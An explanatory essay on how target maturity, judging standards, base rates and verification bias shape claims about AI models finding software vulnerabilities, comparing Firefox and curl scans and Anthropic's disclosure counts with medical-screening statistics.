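# How the difficulty of the target shapes claims about AI vulnerability finding

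## What a vulnerability-finding claim contains

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not, such as reveal a password or run the attacker's code. Specialists have looked for these flaws for decades, by reading code and with automatic tools, and large language models now do the same work. The people who run such models usually report one number, either how many flaws the model found or what share of its reports were correct. That number depends on the model, but also on the code it searched, who ran the search and with what tools, and who checked the results, so readers who take it as a measure of the model are only partly right.

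Two results from spring 2026 show the difficulty. In April, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model then available only to selected partners. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), described a scan of curl with the same model in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Curl is a data-transfer tool and library that runs on billions of devices. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one of them and rated it low in severity.

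Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, but Stenberg called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He added that he could speak only for one repository.

A reader may infer from the 271 flaws found in Firefox that this model, using Mozilla's tooling, could find many flaws in a browser that experts had been testing for years. The number does not show what share of Firefox's flaws the model caught, or how many it would find in another program. A reader may infer from the one vulnerability found in curl that a single scan turned up little that curl's team would call a vulnerability, in code that other AI tools had just examined. Those tools had prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. It would be wrong to infer that curl had almost no vulnerabilities left, because by November the project had confirmed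 81 in 2026 alone, as Stenberg reported in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026).

Firefox is also a far larger program than curl, and the two searches differed in other ways. Mozilla ran its own search with its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, directs its search and checks its output. Someone whom Stenberg does not name ran the curl scan, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that he could not share the prompts or the details of the process. Neither party published what its search had cost. Mozilla's engineers and curl's maintainers each judged the bugs by their own project's rules. Because all of these factors differed at once, nobody can attribute the gap between 271 and one to the model or the target alone.

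### The vocabulary of flaws

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but a bug becomes a vulnerability when somebody could use it to do harm. For a vulnerability, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a weakness that "can be exploited, causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". An exploit is the program or input that does the harm.

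A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for encoding and decoding video, shows how a bug can differ from a vulnerability, and a vulnerability from a working exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own account of the model. The decoder divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table's entries can go no higher than 65,535, which the decoder also uses to mean "no slice yet", but the slice counter has no such limit. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the number of the last slice matches the "no slice yet" value, so the decoder treats an empty position as a real neighbour and writes outside the allocated memory. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Carlini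 and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into an exploit.

The same caution applies to the Firefox count. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla explains that one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because attackers must chain several together to get through its layers of defence. Mozilla also says its engineers generally do not build exploits to test whether an attacker could use a bug.

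A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack that exploits one. The security writer Bruce Schneier titled his 2026 post on the Mozilla announcement *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The title is correct as Carlini and colleagues use the word, but it does not mean that anyone had attacked Firefox through those flaws.

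Before language models, developers had three main kinds of automatic tools for finding flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Static analysis examines the code without running it. A memory sanitizer (the best known is AddressSanitizer) adds checks that stop a program with an error report when it reads or writes memory it should not touch. Over time, developers repair the flaws these tools reveal, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones the tools miss. Years of fuzzing had missed the FFmpeg flaw, for example. Target maturity is the amount of testing, auditing and repair that code has already had. A hardened target is mature and also has built-in defences, such as Firefox's practice of confining each website to a separate restricted process.

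The remaining terms describe what happens after someone finds a flaw. A maintainer manages an open-source project's code and decides what goes into a release, often as a volunteer. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* recommends coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, they prepare a fix, and the details become public only when users can install the fix. Some projects pay finders through a bug bounty. Firefox's awards ranged from $500 to $20,000, depending on severity and report quality, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025).

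A CVE record is a public catalogue entry that gives a disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. The software's maker often issues the record, and the CVE Program expects that issuing records will involve judgement and that people will disagree about the outcome. The number of records can therefore differ from the number of flaws. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally into collective records, and three such records for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, including the 271.

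### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a system examines a set of items (functions, files or candidate reports), and somebody then establishes which ones contain a vulnerability. Every item falls into one cell of this table.

| | Real vulnerability | No vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **System reports it** | true positive | false positive |
| **System does not report it** | false negative | true negative |

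Four proportions come from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all items that contain a real vulnerability, whatever the system reports.
- Precision is the share of reported items that are real: true positives divided by the whole upper row.
- Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the system reports: true positives divided by the whole left column.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that the system wrongly flags: false positives divided by the whole right column.

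Yield, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities for a given budget, is a plain count and needs only the upper left cell.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of reports that are wrong. A system that flags ten out of a thousand clean functions has a false-positive rate of one per cent, but if it correctly flags only ten others, half of its reports are wrong. Bayes' theorem connects the two figures through the base rate. The term "true positive rate" also has two meanings. Statisticians use it for recall, whereas Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirmed, which is precision.

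For the curl scan, only the upper row is known. It has one true positive and four false positives, if a false positive is anything the curl team declined to call a vulnerability. Precision is therefore one in five. Recall is unknown but was probably low. By Stenberg's figures, the average curl vulnerability is more than eight years old when reported, so most of those reported after May were presumably already in the code the model read. The false-positive rate has no single value, since the number of clean items depends on whether one counts lines, functions or files. For Firefox, even the upper row is incomplete, because Mozilla gives the 271 but not the number of reports that its harness or its engineers rejected.

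### The parts of a claim

A claim that someone can check has nine parts. The table sets them out for the two searches.

| Part | Firefox, April 2026 | curl, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Web browser, mature and hardened | Transfer tool and library, about 178,000 lines of code |
| Version | Fixes shipped in Firefox 150 | A recent development version |
| Budget | No public figure | No public figure |
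| Harness | Mozilla's own; writes and runs test cases | Copies of the model read files and recheck candidates against the source |
| Candidates | No public figure | 35 findings, five of them called confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Number checked | No public figure | All five |
| Who checked | Mozilla's engineers | curl's security team |
| Confirmed | 271 | 1 |
| Severity | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | 1 low |

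The harness may matter as much as the target. Mozilla's system had to produce a test case that triggered the flaw, while the curl report describes rechecking findings by reading the source further.

The quoted cost of finding a vulnerability is misleading if it leaves out the runs that found nothing. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. They found one serious flaw, which was 27 years old, and several dozen lesser ones. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but as they point out, that figure makes sense only in hindsight.

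Claims about the same project can differ by large factors depending on whether they count candidates, checked reports, confirmed flaws or repaired flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running tally of what its models have found in open-source software, which stood at 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent) as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and repaired 629 of the flaws.

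The 94.2 per cent figure covers only the reviewed findings. Anthropic sends critical and high-severity findings to review first, so the figure may not hold for the other 31,590. A finding counts as real even if somebody had already reported the bug, or if the maintainers are unlikely to repair it because it falls outside what they try to defend against. Of the reports that reached maintainers, 3,225 went to them directly, without the independent check. Anthropic regards the number of repairs as the more reliable sign of impact, but repairs take time.

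A vulnerability's severity rating depends on who assigns it. One of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-8926, could make the program pick up a different user's password for the same site from a stored password file. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026) records the curl project's rating of low. *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same flaw with a score of 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. That score is on a standard scale that the curl project declines to use, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Mozilla bases its "high" rating on the kind of memory error that AddressSanitizer reports. The 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox and the one low-severity flaw in curl were therefore not rated on the same scale.

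### The thesis to test

This suggests that a count of flaws or a precision figure depends on both the system and the target, and doesn't carry over to another target without adjustment. The curl record supports this for counts. Stenberg notes that every earlier AI tool led to more bug fixes than the Mythos scan did, and he attributes this to the order in which the tools arrived, because the first ones had more bugs to find, and easier ones. If Mythos Preview had come first, its count would probably have been large.

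The effect of a target's difficulty on precision is less clear. Before the Mythos work, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and Carlini and colleagues report that every one was real. They credit AddressSanitizer, which they say perfectly separates real memory errors from imagined ones. Firefox was already a hardened target, so a scarcity of flaws does not by itself ruin precision, and a harness that tests each candidate by running it might keep precision high on almost any code. If so, the target's difficulty would affect the number of findings but largely not their precision. But Mozilla puts the yield of that earlier collaboration at 22 security-sensitive bugs fixed in Firefox 148. Unless the rest were fixed in other releases, most of the 112 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and precision was perfect only if any real bug counts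 as a correct finding.

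## Deciding what counts as a correct finding

Medical researchers judge a screening test by comparing its results with a reference standard, a procedure whose results they accept as correct. For a cancer scan, this might be a biopsy. For a vulnerability report, it is usually the judgement of the maintainer, a hired security firm or the finder. One judge may check only whether the defect exists, while others check whether an attacker could use it, whether it is new, or whether it is as severe as reported. The precision of a set of reports, such as the 112 Firefox bugs, therefore can't be calculated until somebody chooses who will judge them and what question the judge will answer.

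### The curl batch of November 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities at their maintainers' request. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic did this because its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and people had managed to review only about 6,000 of them. Projects that enrol receive the model's reports without waiting for a human check.

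A curl maintainer enrolled the project at the end of October, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. Each came with a reproducer, which is a program or input that triggers the flaw, and many came with a suggested patch. Stenberg reported that by 18 November curl's maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". They rejected the other four because three described behaviour that was not a bug and one was completely wrong.

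The precision of this batch is 5/45 (11 per cent) if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 41/45 (91 per cent) if any real defect counts. The first figure is needed to judge how much danger the scan removed for curl's users, while the second is more useful for judging whether the model reports flaws that don't exist.

The looser figure leaves out 23 findings in the same email that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote. If any real defect counts as a correct finding, these should be included. Precision over all 68 findings would then be between 60 per cent, if none of the 23 is real, and 94 per cent, if all are.

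The stricter figure depends on when the maintainers gave their verdicts. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives an interim count. Of the 34 reports curl had published by then, the maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities and rejected 19, with nine still waiting. The final count was five, so if both counts are right, the maintainers must have reversed at least one confirmation. Curl had also recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Any comparison with an older batch will therefore partly measure the change of rule. Outsiders can check the verdicts, because curl now assesses reports of low and medium severity in public, and Stenberg has invited people to scrutinise them.

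Other sets of findings by Anthropic's models divide in a similar way. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, a cryptography library, as saying that 72 of the 74 reports his project received were valid and that five became CVEs. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a sample of 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical, which penetration testers assessed for Anthropic. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), a May progress report on the company's programme to find flaws in important software, covers an older and larger set of 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside security firms checked nearly all of them, and Anthropic checked the rest.

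| Findings | Judge | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, 45 | curl's maintainers | Real defect: 91% | Vulnerability: 11% |
| wolfSSL, 74 | wolfSSL | Valid report: 97% | Received a CVE: 7% |
| Scanner sample, 97 | Penetration testers | Real defect: 99% | Also new and fit to disclose: 88% |
| Severe findings to May, 1,752 | Mostly outside firms | Real defect: 91% | Also high or critical: 62% |

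The looser figures all lie between 91 and 99 per cent, while the stricter ones range from 7 to 88. These figures can't be used to rank the projects, because the stricter standards differ. A CVE is a demanding standard at wolfSSL, whose *SECURITY REPORT TEMPLATE* rules one out for any report without a working proof of concept and also requires the reporter to explain who the attacker is and what harm follows. A valid report that received no CVE may still have described a weakness worth fixing.

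### Anthropic's public count

The table follows Anthropic's running tally of 2 November 2026, its disclosure dashboard, stage by stage.

| Stage | Findings | What the stage means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude produced a distinct crash or a hypothesis about a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms examined it |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | The firm confirmed a real bug |
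| Reported after review | 1,862 | Maintainers received a checked report |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Maintainers received a report without that check |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | The two routes together, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers responded |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers released a fix after the report |

The 94.2 per cent rate excludes the 3,225 reports sent directly to maintainers, which were 63 per cent of all the reports they received. Some were sent directly because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic labels the whole group as possibly containing false positives. Meanwhile, over 4,000 findings that the firms had judged valid had not reached maintainers. Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report them all, though some were presumably already known.

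The firms use a loose standard that also accepts known bugs and bugs outside a project's threat model, which describes the attackers and inputs the project tries to defend against. Anthropic defends this standard as practical because the firms judge each finding before it is reported, when they don't yet have the maintainer's opinion. That reason is sound, but the loose standard means that the 94.2 per cent should be compared with curl's 91 per cent rather than its 11 per cent. VulnCheck cites curl's rejections as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate, but the firms would probably have passed most of the 36 "just bugs" in the curl batch as well if they had applied their own rule.

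### Partial verification bias

The firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates and did not choose them at random. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call the resulting error partial verification bias. It arises when only some of the people tested have the reference procedure, and the test result influences who does.

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 of them are ill. The scan flags 80 of the ill people and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones. If doctors biopsy all 170 people flagged, they can work out that the scan's precision is 80/170, or 47 per cent, but they can't calculate its recall because they don't biopsy the 20 ill people it missed.

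The doctors could also biopsy a tenth of the 830 people the scan did not flag. On average, they would find two ill people among those 83. If they simply added these two to the 80 the scan caught, they would calculate its recall as 80 out of 82, or 98 per cent. But each person in the sample represents ten people, so they should count 20 missed cases, which gives the true recall of 80 per cent.

Estimates of precision can also mislead if the doctors choose which of the flagged people to test. Of 170 people flagged, they might biopsy only the 60 with the most alarming scans and find that 50 are ill. Precision in that group is 83 per cent, but that figure may not hold for the other 110.

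Anthropic's figures leave both recall and precision uncertain. Recall is unknown because no one has checked the code in which Claude reported nothing. Checking it would be hard, since an auditor who reads a function and finds no flaw may have missed one. Precision is uncertain because 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates have not been reviewed. It would be 16 per cent if none of those were real and 99 per cent if all of them were. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the unreviewed candidates differ from the reviewed ones.

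The May figures show that the review strongly favoured severe findings. Claude had rated 27 per cent of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. That group accounted for 1,587 of the 1,726 findings the firms had validated by then, or 92 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

A rough calculation suggests that this selection had little effect on the looser kind of precision. In May, 1,726 findings were valid, or 90.8 per cent of those reviewed, which implies that about 1,900 were reviewed. Subtracting the 1,752 severe ones leaves about 150 findings of lower severity, of which 139, or some 93 per cent, were real. This group is small, and nobody has said how the reviewers picked it, but the curl batch gave a similar result. The scanner rated all 45 of its curl reports medium or low, and the maintainers, who judged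 every one, found that 91 per cent described real defects. Claude's less severe findings may well be real about as often as its severe ones. It is much less certain how many are vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standards, but only five of the 45 curl reports were, which is a reason to expect a low share.

Reviewers can avoid much of this bias by sampling randomly within each severity level and weighting the results by the number of findings in each level. Anthropic did something close to this in May. Claude had rated 6,202 candidates severe, and the firms confirmed that rating for 62.4 per cent of the 1,752 that were reviewed. Anthropic applied that percentage only to the 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This is safer than applying one rate to findings of every severity, but it assumes that the reviewed findings were typical of the 6,202.

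### VulnCheck's objections

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has been the most persistent critic of these counts. His main evidence is the ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its dashboard. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details that lets Anthropic prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw before a fix exists. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Of these, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. VulnCheck asks how Anthropic's claimed precision could rise from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent while withdrawals and duplicates outnumbered fixes.

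Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details, because an edit produces a new hash and so a new entry. The 419 withdrawals are therefore not all false reports. Even if every one were a false report that the firms had wrongly passed, precision among the reviewed findings would fall only to 87.7 per cent.

In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding repeats another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck instead treats the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. Repeats inflate a count of flaws without making any report false. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent to maintainers, after discovering that many reported findings were repeats. It did not lower the candidate total, which may still include some. The criticism was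 therefore largely right about the size of the counts.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found counts that do not match. In September the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. The fix counts still differed in November, at 629 and 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and noted that the larger number includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, whereas VulnCheck used the ledger's status label. Delay may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

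Coverage of the ledger has introduced further errors. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated. Most of these entries cannot have had outside review, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers were sent without it.

The small number of patches has caused the most suspicion. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data", because the company had announced so many vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched almost none. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days finders allow for repairs. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. The volunteers who write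 the patches were also so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down.

The first reason explains less now, because Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May and more than five months later knew of only 629 patches in total. The other two may still hold, and neither implies that the reports were wrong. An unpatched report may describe a real flaw that a maintainer has not reached, or a minor one that can wait. Maintainers also patch ordinary bugs, so a patch does not prove that a report found a vulnerability. The number of patches gives a minimum for how many reports led to a repair, but it is a poor estimate of precision because it depends on maintainers' time and priorities as well as on whether the reports were correct.

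### Severity inflation

A report can correctly identify a defect but misjudge its severity. For *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) looked in September at the entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity suspects that Claude made a generic judgement without expert instructions on how to rate severity. Outsiders cannot test this because, as Garrity complains, Anthropic does not publish the individual judgements behind each rating, such as whether an attacker must first log in.

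The gap of 40 points probably overstates the bias. Severe findings go to review first, so they make up 91.5 per cent of the ledger, compared with 27 per cent of all candidates in May. When people select cases because one rater scored them high, a second rater will usually score them lower on average, even if the first does not generally exaggerate. This happens because the selection includes cases that the first rater scored too high by chance, while those scored too low go unreviewed.

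The maintainers' ratings are also a selected sample, because they typically come from published advisories. Reports that maintainers dismissed as ordinary bugs mostly have no rating, so the 51.3 per cent describes findings that had already passed a stricter test. This would make the gap look smaller than it is. To measure the bias properly, a firm would have to rate a random sample of all candidates without seeing Claude's ratings and count the disagreements in both directions.

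Anthropic has acknowledged that its reports can overstate severity, and the outside firms confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69 per cent of the severe findings they judged real. In the curl batch, the inflation took another form. The scanner rated almost every finding low, but even a low rating means a vulnerability, and curl's maintainers judged 36 of the 45 not serious enough to count as one.

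### How maturity changes the verdict

A project that has handled vulnerability reports for many years tends to write down what it counts as a vulnerability. It documents the limits of its functions, the inputs it trusts and the duties of the programs that call it. A newer project may have no such rules. If a library crashes when the calling program passes it a malformed setting, a maintainer without a written policy may see a memory error and accept the report as a vulnerability. A project whose documentation makes the caller responsible for valid settings would treat the same crash as an ordinary bug.

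Target maturity can therefore lower measured precision in two ways. Years of testing and repair leave fewer real vulnerabilities to find, and the project's written limits narrow the definition of "real vulnerability", so it rejects reports that another project would accept. A low acceptance rate on a mature target may reflect either effect, but the curl batch is probably an example of the second. If the only problem had been a lack of vulnerabilities to find, the model should have reported many defects that did not exist, but it reported at most four. A month earlier, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) had described the pattern, calling AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

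The evidence for this link between maturity and rejection is thin. It rests mostly on curl and wolfSSL, and no one has published comparable verdicts from young projects. OSS Scanner will not supply them soon, because it mainly accepts established software. Some mature projects also use a broader definition. Mozilla, for example, does not require proof that an attacker could use a bug. Small projects may also leave reports unanswered, leaving no verdict to compare. In a fairer test, the same judges would assess reports on young and mature projects under one written rule, and the maintainers' verdicts would be recorded separately. Anthropic's outside firms already work across hundreds of projects, but the published rate combines them all.

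Written rules could also help a scanner. Pogorelec reports that maintainers who enrol in OSS Scanner can specify which inputs it should treat as malicious and how it should rate severity. Mature projects have already written down most of these rules. If the model applies them before it reports, it should send maintainers fewer ordinary bugs labelled as vulnerabilities. Its precision by the maintainers' standard could then rise even though the code has no more flaws than before.

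## Calculating how many reports will be right

Once a correct finding is defined, the base rate, recall and false-positive rate determine the precision to expect from a search. Suppose a detector examines all 10,000 functions in a target, 100 of which are vulnerable, with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

The detector flags 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 clean ones, which makes 495 false reports. Precision is therefore 80 out of 575, or 14 per cent. Most of the reports are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only 5 per cent of clean functions, because clean functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 99 to 1.

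Now suppose that years of testing and repair have left only five vulnerable functions. The same detector flags four of them, along with about 500 of the 9,995 clean functions, and its precision drops below 1 per cent.

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 100 | 5 |
| Clean functions | 9,900 | 9,995 |
| True reports | 80 | 4 |
| False reports | 495 | about 500 |
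| Precision | 14% | 0.8% |

On the first target, a maintainer would read about six false reports for every true one. On the second, it would be 125. Bayes' theorem gives the same results for any target:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

### The calculation in odds

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The first target has 100 vulnerable functions and 9,900 clean ones, so the odds that a function is vulnerable are 1 to 99 before the detector runs. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 80/5, or 16. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 16 to 99 that a flagged function is vulnerable, which is again a probability of 14 per cent. On the second target, the odds rise from 1 to 1,999 to 16 to 1,999, a probability of 0.8 per cent.

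This form can also be used to calculate how good a detector would have to be. For half the reports on the second target to be right, the final odds must be 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 1,999. If recall stays at 80 per cent, the false-positive rate has to fall from 5 per cent to 0.04 per cent, or four false alarms in almost 10,000 clean functions. Better recall would barely help, because a detector that caught all five vulnerable functions would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and a precision of still only 1 per cent.

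Curl's November batch differs greatly from the second target, because only four of its 45 reports described no real defect. If the functions in curl's 178,000 lines of code average 40 lines, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would have produced more than 200 false reports. The scanner's rate was evidently far lower, perhaps because it had a reproducer for each report, whereas the detector in the worked example only reads code, with no later check.

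### From disease screening to AI agents

Medical researchers worked out these measures first. In *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Feinstein credits Yerushalmy with introducing the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" in 1947. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, so the false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

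*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to software that monitors a computer network for attacks. It began with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99 per cent accurate for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones, a precision of 2 per cent. Axelsson compared this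 requirement with published test results and found that a few systems came close, but several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks.

Dolan-Gavitt used the same disease example, with the same figures, in his 2025 conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. He works at XBOW, which builds AI agents that attack software to expose its flaws. His slide on the example ends with "Vulnerabilities are rare!", and he used it to explain why XBOW does not let a language model confirm its own findings.

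A search for vulnerabilities lowers its own base rate, because developers fix what it finds, whereas Axelsson's network faces new intrusions every day. Repeated cancer screening is a closer comparison. *Participation, yield, and interval carcinomas in three rounds* describes a programme that tested people's stool for hidden blood every two years and offered a colonoscopy to those who tested positive. The share of participants who tested positive barely changed, but precision for advanced neoplasia (cancers and high-risk growths) halved. The last two columns below are calculated from the others, assuming that people who skipped the colonoscopy were like those who had one.

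| Round | Tested positive | Precision | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 54% | 44 | 37 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 42% | 33 | 46 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 27% | 19 | 52 |

True positives may have fallen because earlier rounds had found and removed many of the growths, but they would also have fallen if the test had missed more of the remaining ones. A falling base rate cannot explain most of the rise in false positives, which may have more to do with the participants' age. Precision therefore fell partly because the test's false-positive rate changed, whereas the worked example assumes that this rate stays fixed.

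A much larger programme in Catalonia invited 2.81 million people over up to seven rounds. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the programme's precision was also highest in the first round. Detection then fell and levelled off above zero, according to AGA's *FIT yields decline after the first round*. Finding flaws in software probably follows the same pattern where developers keep adding code, because new code brings new flaws.

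### What counts as one item

A base rate also depends on whether the items are lines, functions, files or whole projects. Suppose the second target's functions sit in 500 files of 20 functions each, and each of the five vulnerable ones is in a different file. Then one file in 100 is vulnerable, compared with one function in 2,000. If the item is the whole project, the base rate is 100 per cent.

Recall and the false-positive rate also change with the unit. A clean file avoids a false alarm only if the detector clears all 20 of its functions. If the errors are independent, that happens to 36 per cent of clean files, so the false-positive rate per file is 64 per cent and precision is still only about 1.4 per cent. Mixing units by combining the 1 per cent base rate for files with the detector's rates for functions would predict a precision of 14 per cent, about ten times too high. Axelsson acknowledged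 that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing his unit at ten log records.

A scan of Pillow, a Python image library, is a real case close to the second target. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, built a scanner that looks for calls to functions that were misused in past vulnerabilities. They ran it on an old version of Pillow in which people had since found 21 vulnerabilities. After automatic filtering, a language model had 8,115 call sites to judge. Only five of the 21 vulnerabilities were among them, a base rate of about one in 1,600 for known flaws.

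A typical run flagged about 134 places and caught one of the five vulnerabilities that reached the model. If all the other reports were false, precision was 0.7 per cent and the likelihood ratio about 12, both close to the worked example. The true precision may be higher, because some of the other reports may describe real flaws that nobody has disclosed. Recall was 20 per cent for the five vulnerabilities that reached the model, but only 5 per cent for all those known to be in the program.

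Researchers who build test sets choose the base rate, and they rarely choose one like Pillow's. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), every function was vulnerable, so precision had to be 100 per cent, as the paper points out. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) includes a test set of 1,019 vulnerable functions and 5,032 benign ones, deliberately imbalanced to resemble real use. Its base rate is 17 per cent, more than 300 times that of the second target.

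On a balanced test set, even a useless detector can have a precision of about 50 per cent. In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a system of four AI agents on 202 pieces of Python code, of which 100 were vulnerable and 102 had been repaired. The system's recall was 82.7 per cent, its false-positive rate 85 per cent and its precision 48.8 per cent. Because 49.5 per cent of the samples were vulnerable, picking samples at random would have been about as precise. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so a report from this system barely changed the odds that the code was vulnerable. On the first target, with 100 vulnerable functions in 10,000, the same rates would give about 83 true reports and more than 8,400 false ones.

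That forecast is probably too pessimistic, because Rajan's clean samples were repaired versions of vulnerable code that sometimes differed from the original by a single check. Most clean functions in a real program look much less suspicious.

### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers call this kind of variation the spectrum effect. A test's recall and false-positive rate depend on how severe the disease is among the sick people tested and how closely the healthy people tested resemble them. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can appear better than it is if a study covers too narrow a range of patients. They argued that broader and more independent studies might have prevented the early enthusiasm for the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which later disappointed doctors.

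*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which affects 10 per cent of the patients who would take it. One study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and found a recall of 97 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. With those rates, 78 per cent of the doctor's positive results would be right. A second study, in the general population, found a recall of 72 per cent and a false-positive rate of 8 per cent. With those rates, only half of the positive results would be right. Both calculations use the same 10 per cent base rate, so the whole difference comes from the people studied.

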